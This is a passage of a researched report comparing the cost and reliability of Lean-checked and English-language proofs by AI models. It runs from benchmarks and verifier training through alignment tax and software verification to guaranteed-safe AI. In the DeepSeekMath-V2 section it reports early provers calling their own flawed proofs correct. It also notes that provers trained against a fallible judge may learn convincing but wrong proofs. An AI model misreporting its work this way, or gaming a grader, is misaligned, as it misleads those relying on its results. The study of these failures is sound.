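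Library gaps can make a proof take much more compute or time, or prevent it altogether. Ganguly and colleagues also tested EUREKA on 450 graduate-level theorems about random processes. It proved 97% of those that needed only existing definitions, and 72% of those about objects that Mathlib doesn't define. The theorems in the second group assume the properties of the missing objects, so EUREKA didn't have to build them. Those theorems may also be harder for other reasons, but the difference fits the experience with Fermat, where most of the work was building the background.

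Compiling usually takes a small part of the time. In EUREKA's searches with a single agent, waiting for the model took 86% of the time and Lean checks took 9%. The checks are quick partly because EUREKA keeps Mathlib loaded on a shared pool of machines instead of reloading it for every test. But in one Putnam search with three helper agents, the helpers spent between 31% and 49% of their time in Lean. In the *h1* study, all 16 attempts at Erdős Problem 125 ended because Lean took too long to respond.

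Very large proofs also need unusual hardware, such as the 96-core computer with 500 gigabytes of memory that Buzzard borrowed for the Fermat code, according to the Xena Project. That code is five to seven times the length of Mathlib but took nearly 20 times as long to compile, so each line took three or four times as much work on average.

Training a Lean prover involves far more checking than using one. Verification was the main limit on the size of the training set for *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The team expanded about 800,000 Lean-checked examples to about 2 million without checking every new proof, because compiling them all would have been "prohibitively expensive". When they checked a random sample of 2,000 unverified proofs, 87.8% were valid. They accepted some wrong proofs in the training data to avoid compiling every one, which would not be acceptable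 for proofs meant for publication.

### The hours that experts spend reading

Informal proofs cost more than the tokens used to write them, because somebody has to check them. The experts in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues spent about 45 minutes checking each university-level proof. At that rate, checking one English proof for each of PutnamBench's 672 problems would take about 500 hours and cost $15,000 even at $30 an hour. The tokens for all of EUREKA's PutnamBench runs cost $112.60 at list prices, not including the computers that ran the Lean checks.

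Research proofs take longer to check. Two Anthropic mathematicians and two outside specialists examined the zeta result, and experts took months to verify Wiles's proof. Incorrect proofs add to the work. According to Anthropic, people submitted 621 of them in the first year after a German prize for Fermat's Last Theorem was announced in 1908. If people had been able to write those proofs in Lean, it would have rejected them all without taking any of a mathematician's time.

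Whether Lean saves money overall depends on how long experts take to read a proof. Aletheia tried 700 Erdős problems and passed 212 answers to people for review, or about 0.3 per problem. If an expert needs three hours per answer and costs $100 an hour, reading adds about $91 per problem attempted, and a Lean version would save money only if it added less than that. At ten hours per answer, the limit rises to about $300, close to what a Lean attempt on an Erdős problem cost in 2026. But money may not be the main constraint, since only a few specialists can judge some of these proofs.

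Formal proofs also need some expert time, because people have to read the final statement and its definitions. A careful reader may also look for tricks in the code. The Next Web reports that Buzzard had an AI agent search the Fermat files for anything other than a definition or a proof. It found about 100 lines, which he read himself.

Adding new material to Mathlib takes much more review. The library had about 3,000 open contributions at the time, with over 600 in the active review queue, and it doesn't accept reviews by AI systems. An agent can fill a library gap for its own use in hours, but adding the result to the shared library may take experts far longer.

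### Which way the ratio is moving

Lean proofs have become much cheaper. In December 2025, Aleph solved 637 PutnamBench problems at $54 each. Eleven months later, EUREKA proved 670 at an average of $0.17 each, over 300 times less. The hardest problems cost more, but not enough to offset this drop. EUREKA's median solved problem took 59 minutes and cost $0.08, while the most expensive 1% cost at least 18 times as much, or about $1.40.

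The exact size of the fall is uncertain because developers calculate costs differently. NEAR AI also reported $0.17 per problem with a DeepSeek model, but Ganguly and colleagues calculate that the same run would cost $0.49 at the prices they use. Estimates for Seed-Prover 1.5 range from about $168 to $300 per problem. These differences are small compared with a 300-fold fall. A more serious concern is that newer models may have been trained on more of PutnamBench's published solutions.

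Lean proofs and English proofs have both become cheaper, so lower Lean prices alone don't show that the ratio of their costs has fallen. The abilities of cheap models are better evidence. In the 2025 algebra tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct English drafts for most of the easier problems but proved none in Lean, so the cost ratio was undefined or enormous. By November 2026, a small DeepSeek model with access to Lean could prove nearly all of PutnamBench for cents. Although the tests differ in their problems and tools, together they make it very likely that the ratio has fallen for exam problems.

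Nobody has published the numbers needed to compare the compute used for formal and informal proofs in research mathematics. The most useful would be the token count for Claude's Lean proof of the zeta result, which could be compared with the 31 million tokens it took to find and write the proof in English.

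## Whether writing formally lowers or raises ability

The cost of a formal proof would be easier to accept if writing Lean also made a model better at mathematics, and harder to accept if it made the model worse. People often argue about this as a single question, but a rule that a system must "use Lean" can mean three different things:

- Lean throughout: the model reasons in Lean tactics, as AlphaProof did, and has no room to think in English.
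- Lean on delivery: the model can reason in any way, but its final proof must pass the kernel.
- Lean on request: the model can answer in English, and calls Lean only when it wants to check something.

The case that writing formally lowers a model's ability is strongest when the model must work in Lean throughout. The opposite case is strongest when the model can choose when to use Lean, because it can then skip Lean wherever it doesn't help.

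### What a model gives up by working only in Lean

An early idea for a proof is usually vague, such as "try induction on the largest element". A model working in English can explore the idea before deciding exactly what to prove, whereas in Lean it must first spend tokens working out the statement, the types and the names of the library theorems.

The size of the loss varied between earlier tests. Reasoning in English first, with extra training for it, tripled DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score on a small set of AIME problems, but it added only a few points to an older prover's score in the *FormalMATH* tests.

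A model that works only in Lean also depends on what Lean's library, Mathlib, covers. In *HERMES*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2025) report that Mathlib has over 56,000 declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items) in algebra but only about 5,800 in geometry and 7,500 in combinatorics. They examined 100 steps of English reasoning that their system had translated into Lean but could neither prove nor disprove. Geometry was the most common subject, with 30 steps.

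Some problems are hard even to state formally because they need long chains of definitions. *OEIS Open* explains that conjectures about integer sequences are less likely to be mistranslated because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations.

OpenAI stayed with English at the 2025 IMO for a different reason. It wanted to improve general reasoning on tasks that no program can check. This argument concerns where to direct training effort, and it could be right even if Lean did not harm a model's mathematical ability.

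### What exact checking adds

The main argument that writing formally raises ability is that a wrong proof can't earn a reward from Lean's kernel. Training that rewards only correct final answers also rewards any faulty steps in the solutions that reach them. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, used formal tools to check the individual steps of model-written solutions. The tools disproved 39.3% of the steps in solutions that reached the right answer, and 52.4% in those that didn't. The true share of bad steps is probably lower, because a faulty translation can make a sound step look false.

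A Lean reward also works on open problems, where there is often no known answer to compare with. *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that even false conjectures are usable tasks, because the model can disprove them.

Checking every attempt slows training, so some researchers trade a little exactness for speed. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether Lean will accept a proof and is right 87.8% of the time. Combining its predictions with the Lean checks that had finished cut the time per training step by about 31% and hardly changed the prover's final single-attempt score on miniF2F. Some wrong rewards during training apparently do little harm, provided that real checks supply the rest.

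Exact checking should help most in long projects, where even rare errors add up. The largest project in *LeanMarathon* has 147 lemmas and theorems. If each had an independent 1% chance of containing an error when written in English, the whole project would be free of errors only 23% of the time. For the 29,511 theorems in Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, even a 50% chance of having no errors would require an error rate below about 1 in 43,000 per theorem. Human mathematicians manage with higher error rates because they can usually repair their mistakes once someone finds them.

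Lean doesn't keep a long project organised, however, as Claude's failed first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem showed.

### The same models with and without Lean

HERMES tests Lean on request fairly directly, because the same models answer the same questions with and without Lean. The main model reasons in English and pauses at important steps. A second model translates the step into Lean, and the system translates the result back into English to check that the meaning hasn't changed. A Lean prover then tries to prove both the step and its negation. The system reports the step to the main model as true, false or undecided, and stores proved steps for use as assumptions later.

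Each model had one attempt per question. HARDMath2 is the hardest of the four benchmarks in the study.

| Model | AIME 2025, English only | AIME 2025, with Lean | HARDMath2, English only | HARDMath2, with Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 30.0% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 63.3% | 86.7% | 23.2% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 70.0% | 25.6% | 33.6% |

The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so o3-mini's gain amounts to seven questions, and some of it may be luck. But all three models also improved on the two easier benchmarks, and scores rose in all 12 comparisons.

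Lean accounts for only part of the gains. HERMES also uses a specialised prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, while the English-only model gets no help. When Ospanov and colleagues replaced that prover with Lean's built-in automation, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 15 AIME questions correctly, down from 20.

A fairer comparison is with a model that writes five English solutions and has a trained judge pick one. Compared with the best of these judges, HERMES solved three more AIME questions with DeepSeek-V3.2, one more with o3-mini and no more with Qwen3-8B. The methods that pick from five solutions used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as HERMES. The limit of 8,192 tokens per problem may also have lowered the English-only scores, because it was tight for models that normally reason at length.

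Translation was a bigger obstacle than proof. On HARDMath2, allowing four attempts at each translation instead of one raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 16.6% to 30.3%, while doing the same for each proof raised it from 23.7% to 30.3%. Even then, human experts found that about one in five of the translated AIME steps didn't faithfully match the English.

These benchmarks grade only final answers, so HERMES shows that Lean can help a model find an answer, but not that it improves the model's English proofs.

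Other comparisons also favor formal reasoning but are harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues trained one model on English reasoning and another on English reasoning interleaved with formal checks. The English-only model answered 163 of 500 mathematics questions correctly, and the model trained with formal checks answered 243. The checks include logic solvers and ordinary program code, so part of the gain may come from more reliable calculation. The method in *Let's Reason Formally* (2025) rewrites each question as a theorem stating that an answer exists, then gives it to a formal reasoner. It beat its English baseline in every subject of MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems.

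*LLM2Cert* (2026) tests Lean outside contest mathematics. A language model proposes certificates, mathematical objects that establish a property of a system, and software tries to verify them. The method verified 57 of 105 systems using only an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. It verified 60 using only Lean and 81 using both. But Lean verified certificates as well as providing feedback, so without it some correct certificates may have failed only because the solver couldn't confirm them.

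Anthropic makes a broader claim about research: "Writing Lean also seems to help Claude prove novel results." The company doesn't report how many results Claude proved without Lean, or how often Claude wrote Lean and failed. Claude may also write more Lean when it is already close to a solution, so Lean could accompany success without causing it. The remark comes from people who watched the model work, which is a good reason to run an experiment, but it is weak evidence without a comparison. An experiment would randomly assign open problems to two groups and give Claude the same budget for both, but allow Lean for only one.

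### Whether training on Lean carries over to English

The specialised provers of 2025 provide little evidence that training a model on Lean improves its English proofs. In the *FATE* tests, Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote far fewer correct English drafts than DeepSeek-R1, but the two models differ in size and starting point as well as in training. A direct test would train one model with Lean rewards and have experts mark its English proofs before and after.

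There is better evidence that labels from Lean can teach a model to check English proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each step of a proof in both English and Lean, without seeing Lean's response. Lean then checked the steps in order. Every step before the first failure counted as correct, and the failing step and all later ones as incorrect. In one six-step proof about a group, the fifth step claims without justification that yxy⁻¹ = x, so the first four steps are labelled correct and the last two incorrect.

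A second model reviewed the failures and removed proofs whose mathematics was sound but whose Lean code was faulty. This left 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the English steps and their labels, without any of the Lean code.

After training on Lean labels, the model labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, up from 48.2%. Training the same model for the same number of updates on PRM800K, a large set of human labels, raised this only to 60.3%. The Lean-trained version also did better on three of four outside benchmarks. It did worse on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K.

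A third copy of the model, trained to find final answers, got much better at finding them but labelled every step correctly in only 48.3% of the proofs, so the improvement didn't come from mathematical practice in general.

The Lean labels were also far from perfect. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two most common types of mathematical error and judged 13 in each sample to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train on the same proofs with labels from a model judge. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice on full proofs rather than from Lean. The practical benefit was also modest. When choosing one of 16 olympiad proofs, the Lean-trained model picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

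### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the trained verifier

The main alternative to formal checking is a language model trained to judge proofs written in English. It needs no formal statement or library, so it can work in any area of mathematics. But the judge can make mistakes, so a prover trained to pass it may learn to write convincing but incorrect proofs.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how DeepSeek tried to avoid this. They collected 17,503 olympiad-style proof problems, had a model write solutions, and asked experts to mark a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and give it a mark. Its reward was

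1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's mark and s′ is the verifier's.

The verifier could earn the full reward even when it gave a bad proof the right mark for invented reasons. So experts also scored the verifier's critiques, and DeepSeek used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the alleged faults are real and justify the mark. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's marks less accurate. The meta-verifier itself produced those quality scores, so they aren't independent evidence that the critiques improved.

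The next step was to train a model to write proofs. Early versions called their own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find a fault. DeepSeek therefore made the model assess its own work, and gave 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the assessment. If the explanation in the assessment gets full marks, the rewards are:

| Proof | The model's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
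| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a fault always pays better than hiding it, and fixing the fault pays best. All this assumes that the verifier notices the fault.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for the verifier to find, so DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check the faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest mark, the proof got that mark. If it confirmed no faults, the proof got the full mark of 1. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human markers completely.

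For the hardest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes all 64 checks. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems, for 83.3% of the points, and scored 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam exam it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best student. All three exams took place before DeepSeek released the model.

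Passing 64 checks sounds almost conclusive, but checks by the same model can share a blind spot, and then repeating them achieves nothing.

### Stricter judges in 2026

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which reuses DeepSeek's cycle of writing, checking and revising, reports a case of lenient automatic grading. The grader gave DeepSeekMath-V2 73.8% on the harder half of an olympiad proof benchmark, 11.9 points more than human experts had given it. Combining the grader's marks by a different rule reduced the difference to 4.2 points.

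In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied the method at the 2026 IMO with three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Their system worked entirely in English and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

The search accepted a proof only if two specially trained versions, judging it eight times each, gave full marks every time. The team tested this rule and several alternatives on 300 difficult proofs:

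| Judges | Full marks needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| One trained version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Two trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Two trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Two trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

A judge can thus be very strict, but only by also rejecting most correct proofs. Lean's kernel doesn't have this tradeoff, although a correct English argument still has to be written in Lean before the kernel can accept it. The error rates are also uncertain because a jury of three other models, rather than human experts, decided which proofs were correct.

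One of the 25 accepted proofs relied on a false symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproves its conclusion. All three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks eight times out of eight. At the IMO, both the system's verifier and the separate jury estimated a score of about 32 points, two more than the actual score. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a "shared blind spot" among the models.

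Repeated judging is also expensive. The contest run used about 4,800 GPU-hours and 2.31 billion tokens. Even at $1 per GPU-hour, which is probably well below the market price, that would cost over 300 times what EUREKA spent on the same six problems in Lean. The two systems use different models, and EUREKA started from ready-made formal statements, so the checking method explains only part of the difference. Still, writing proofs in English isn't always cheaper when the developer wants strong assurance without human graders.

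### Reasoning freely and delivering Lean

A system can also combine a trained verifier with Lean. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one, used for its hardest tests, that writes solutions in English, filters them with the self-verification method from DeepSeekMath-V2, and gives those that pass to an agent that writes Lean. A lenient verifier does little harm here, because Lean rejects any faulty proof that gets through. The system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam exam, and comparator accepted every proof.

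DeepSeek's English-only system had scored 118 on the previous year's Putnam exam. The exams and the underlying models differ, so the newer system's two extra points don't show that Lean improved the mathematics. But having to write its proofs in Lean didn't stop the newer system from solving a whole exam, given enough computing time.

The requirement is harder to meet in areas where a model doesn't know the library well. *LeanCat* (2025) tests category theory, the abstract study of mathematical structures and the maps between them. Gemini 3 Pro solved 8% of the problems with four separate attempts at each and 12% when it could read Lean's errors and revise. A search tool for Mathlib raised its success rate on the medium problems from 7.5% to 17.5% and enabled it to solve at least one hard problem, up from none. The mathematics was the same with and without the tool, so more than half of its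 success on the medium problems depended on finding the right parts of the library.

Specialised provers can have the opposite weakness of using English reasoning poorly. *MathAdv* reports that hints in English helped general models but sometimes made specialised provers worse. Similarly, human-written solutions slightly lowered scores in the *FormalMATH* tests. This weakness probably comes from narrow training rather than from having to write in Lean.

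Training can combine formal and informal reasoning. ByteDance Seed trained Seed-Prover 1.5 to prove theorems directly from the formal statement, from an English sketch, and from a summary of its own failed attempts. If the model could prove a theorem only with the summary, ByteDance Seed kept the theorem as an exercise in direct proof, so that the model might learn to prove it without the summary.

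## What requiring machine-checkable output would cost a developer

An AI developer that had to supply machine-checked proofs with its models' work would lose some ability, time or money relative to rivals that didn't, and this loss is the requirement's competitiveness cost. The idea comes from writing on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, where it is usually called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines it as the extra cost of an aligned AI compared with an unaligned one.

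The alignment tax could be zero. At the other extreme, which Alignment Forum's *alignment tax* calls "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all its performance, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. Christiano suggests either getting developers to accept the tax, by persuasion or agreement, or reducing it. The fall in the price of Lean proofs since 2025 is an example of reducing it.

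Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes between performance, cost and date competitiveness. Requiring machine-checkable proofs can hurt a developer on any of the three. A model that must reason entirely in Lean may solve fewer problems. A model that only has to give its final proof in Lean may solve just as many, but at a higher cost, and its developer may announce a theorem weeks after a rival because the Lean file wasn't ready.

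Young (2026) points out in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* that the term had no mathematical definition, although researchers had measured parts of it, such as lower scores on reasoning tests after training on human feedback. Simple accounting is enough to see what matters for a proof requirement.

### When a proof pays for itself

A formal result is cheaper overall than an informal one when

c_F + s + e_F·L < c_N + h + e_N·L

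Here c_F and c_N are the costs of producing the result formally and in natural language. A person must check that the formal statement matches the intended one, which costs s, and an expert must review the informal version, which costs h. e_F and e_N are the chances that an error gets past these checks, and L is the damage from such an error.

The numbers in this example are invented, with L set at $10,000:

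| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the result | $300 | $20 |
| Human checking | $50 | $500 |
| Chance of an undetected error | 0.5% | 5% |
| Expected damage | $50 | $500 |
| Total | $400 | $1,020 |

Formal output has a $620 advantage, although it costs 15 times as much to produce. If the other numbers stay fixed, informal output becomes the better choice when the proof costs more than $920, when checking the statement costs more than $670, or when e_F rises above 6.7%.

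The comparison can also reverse if nobody would have paid for the expert review. The informal total is then $20 + 0.05L and the formal total is $350 + 0.005L, so the proof is cheaper only if L, the damage from an error, exceeds about $7,300. This estimate favors the informal result, since its error rate would presumably rise without a reviewer. The proof isn't worth its cost for a throwaway script or a homework answer.

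### From theorems to software

Software is the obvious place to test how far the mathematical results generalise. To verify a program, one writes a specification, usually a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the output, and proves that the program meets it. If the task is to find the largest number in a non-empty list, the postcondition is that the result belongs to the list and no element exceeds it. The proof covers every non-empty list, not just those in a test suite.

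*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether nine general models could write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program met it. The models worked in three languages. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, leave much of the proof to an SMT solver, while Lean needs an explicit proof. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and could read the error messages between them.

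| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The tasks differ between languages, but *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 77 classical algorithms in all three and found the same order. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. A rule that required Lean would therefore have been much harder to meet in early 2026 than one that accepted any verifier.

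By late 2026 Lean was no longer a serious obstacle on these benchmarks. Ganguly and colleagues ran EUREKA on three of them, at an average of 6 to 10 cents per task. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) lists the best scores that the creators of VERINA and NTP4VC first reported.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model wrote | Lean score in the benchmark's own paper | EUREKA, November 2026 |
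|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | Proof | 4.9% (2025) | 99.5% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | Program and proof | 7.8% (February 2026) | 100% |
| NTP4VC | 600 | Proof | 3.0% (early 2026) | 97.5% |

The earlier models had far smaller budgets and often no chance to revise, so some of the improvement in the table comes from those differences rather than from better models. Other provers had also made much of the gain before EUREKA. Ganguly and colleagues report that Harmonic's Aristotle proved 84.7% of VERINA in 2025, and that Goedel-Code-Prover, which was given the programs, reached 62.3% on AlgoVeri. EUREKA also disproved the one remaining VERINA task, whose specification lacked a necessary precondition.

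### Verified code against ordinary code

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, made a direct comparison with ordinary programming. They collected 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust and, in May 2026, tested ten models with one attempt at each task. GPT-5.5 was the strongest:

| Task | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Write the program from an English description | 97.5% |
| Write the formal specification from the description | 57.2% |
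| Prove a given program against a given specification | 13.8% |
| Do all three from the description alone | 6.8% |

A developer who accepted a requirement for machine-checkable proofs that spring, and allowed one attempt per problem, would have gone from solving nearly every problem to solving one in 15. Much of that loss came from allowing only one attempt. GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% of a 200-problem subset when it could read the verifier's errors and repair its proof up to ten times.

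Five months later, the proof step cost almost nothing. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the programs and specifications into Lean, producing 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, with a median time of 3.4 minutes and a median cost of $1.20. The team makes the verifier it tested, but Lean's kernel accepted the proofs. Lean wasn't essential to the result, since Opus 5.5 also proved in Verus 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, though those reference proofs had been public for months.

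In a second run, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, which cut the recorded cost from $1,792 to $643. That total includes Opus 5.5's work on the 179 theorems Luna couldn't prove, so the easy cases cost less than $643.

Proofs about more realistic code are harder. Real programs store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a proof must show that no sum overflows and no index runs off the end of an array, even when the mathematics is trivial. Ganguly and colleagues, the AWS-led team that built EasyProver, another Lean agent, had models write Rust solutions to programming problems, translated those into Lean, and had a model write statements about them. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, which state a function's full obligations. Some of the unproved statements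 may be false, since a model wrote them. The sample left out statements that the model had been asked to make false and those refuted by a quick search for counterexamples, but that search couldn't test every statement.

Lwin reports that Claude Opus 5, at its higher effort setting, solved 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, which draws on code from existing Lean projects. Only 89 of those solutions passed a strict rule on axioms, so the policy for accepting proofs can matter more than the choice of model.

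### The specification becomes the expensive part

In nearly all these tests, someone other than the model supplied the specification. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the model has to write it. They took 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and built a formal specification and a verified fix for each. In one issue, a user complains that the vertical axis of a certain kind of histogram doesn't stretch to fit the plot. The formal specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch a point.

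Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to fix the issues under several conditions. These are its results with Lean:

| What the model received | Fix passes hidden tests | Fix passes tests and has a matching proof |
|---|---|---|
| The issue only, ordinary coding | 85.0% | Not required |
| The issue and a verifier, and wrote its own specification | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| The issue, a verifier and a correct specification | 95.2% | 93.6% |

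The scores in the last two columns come from separate runs, so adding the proof requirement can appear to help. The requirement barely reduced Opus 4.8's ability, but it did not help either when the model wrote its own specification. With a correct specification, the model fixed about ten more of every hundred issues, partly because the specification showed which functions to change.

Opus 4.8 wrote specifications separately, without a patch, and three model auditors judged whether the specifications were adequate. In Lean, 61.4% passed. Those that failed usually described part of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest, so a program could satisfy them without fixing the issue.

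Ordinary testing also misses errors. When an auditor wrote extra tests for the patches from ordinary coding, the share of issues with an acceptable fix fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the patches that had passed every hidden test failed the extra ones. The auditor counted any difference in behaviour from the official fix as a failure, and some differences may be harmless. Still, an e_N of 5% looks low for code that only a test suite has checked.

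But e_F can be high too. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier method for generating Dafny programs and found that Dafny accepted 99.1% of its output on the HumanEval coding benchmark. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition. Dafny checked that those programs were well formed and would stop, but not that they gave the right answer. A postcondition can also be too weak to rule out wrong answers. If the postcondition for the largest-number task requires only that the result is at least zero, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 will pass.

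Vempaty and colleagues' system requires each verified component to have at least one postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified Rust programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. If e_F were 11.5% in the invented example, the formal total would be about $1,500, well above the informal $1,020. A developer can lower that rate by also running tests, which are still worth running when there is a proof.

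A developer that pays people to write the specifications can still get faulty ones. CLEVER is a Lean benchmark of 161 programming tasks with human-written reference specifications. For each task, a model must write its own specification, prove it equivalent to the reference, and then write and verify a program. In 2025, the best systems completed 1 task. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) completed up to 59 with newer agents and found faults in 80 of the 161 references. CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings and accepted them all. The agents completed between 75.2% and 96.2% of the tasks whose references and other fixed parts were sound, although these figures count specifications as valid if the agents themselves judged them so.

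So $50 is plausible for checking the statement of a theorem about whole numbers, but optimistic for a large program. Galois' 2025 account, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, describes an expert who used Claude Code to formalise a paper on concurrent programs. More than 60% of the resulting Lean code was definitions, which a person would have to audit. The expert thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand, mainly because of rare conceptual mistakes that Lean didn't flag. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

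### Programs that are easy to prove

Requiring a proof can also change the program a model writes. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding an item in a sorted list. Binary search repeatedly halves the range where the item could be, so a million entries need about 20 comparisons. A simple scan from the beginning may need a million, but is much easier to prove correct. If the specification only requires a correct answer, a model that must also prove its program correct may choose the scan.

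A program can be proved correct and still be slow, which affects users every time they run it and makes the product less competitive. A developer can add a speed requirement, but proving running time takes more work. Li and colleagues instead have the model plan the program and proof together, and reject plans that break instructions about the algorithm. This raised solve rates by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of two simpler methods, so developers can avoid slow programs without proving fewer programs correct.

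### Work that has no specification

Even in software, some changes offer no suitable property to prove. When Ma and colleagues applied their method to 266 larger tasks, 22 failed with every verifier because the fix didn't change anything that a precondition or postcondition could describe. Most of those fixes only renamed or moved code.

Tasks outside software and mathematics usually have no agreed formal definition of success. Two competent people may disagree about whether a particular answer is a fair summary, sound medical advice or a persuasive letter. A developer could write a formal definition anyway, but a proof would show only that the output meets that definition, and a model could meet it with work nobody wants. Cheaper provers don't help, because the difficulty is in writing the right definition. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, no proof can establish that a specification matches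 an informal intention.

Partial specifications are more promising. A developer can't formally define a good assistant, but can require that its code never writes outside a given folder or that an access rule never admits an unauthorised user. Industry already verifies software of this kind. Lean FRO's *About* lists Amazon's Cedar, a language for access policies, and cryptographic algorithms in Microsoft's SymCrypt library. In both areas, people largely agree on what the code must do, so s is manageable, and an error can do a lot of damage, so L is large.

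### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, makes the most ambitious case for requiring proofs. They argue that tests can't give enough assurance for AI systems that might do catastrophic harm, because a test covers only the situations it includes. They propose a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model. The certificate may be a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof.

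Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this idea and initially directed by Dalrymple. The plan was for advanced AI to help experts write the world models and specifications, and then to help prove that a more limited system, such as one that balances an electricity grid, stays within safe bounds. Proof-writing looks much easier now than when the programme began in 2024. General models that weren't trained to write proofs can prove all of VeriContest, and an open model can prove nearly all of VERINA. Writing the world models and specifications hasn't become easier in the same way.

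In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson objected that a proof gives certainty about symbols and not about the physical world. A certificate that a drug is harmless would be only as reliable as the model of human biology behind it, and no such model is good enough. Supporters reply that a world model can be deliberately cautious and cover every behaviour that scientists can't rule out. This may work for a power grid, but a model of biology that cautious might never allow anything to be certified, leaving the developer with no usable output. The dispute is about how many useful tasks fall between those two cases.

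Another criticism is that "harm" is as hard to formalise as "good advice". The usual reply is that safety needs only a boundary, such as a maximum temperature or a list of forbidden actions. This reply is convincing where engineers already work with such limits, but weaker for a general assistant, because a conversation can do harm that no one thought to write a rule against.

A developer can verify what a neural network produces, even if critics are right to doubt that anyone could verify a network with hundreds of billions of parameters. Mathematicians do this when they accept a Lean proof without knowing how the model found it. The approach works for a program or a plan that people can inspect before using it, but it works for an agent that acts continuously only if a simpler verified system can block each unsafe action in time.

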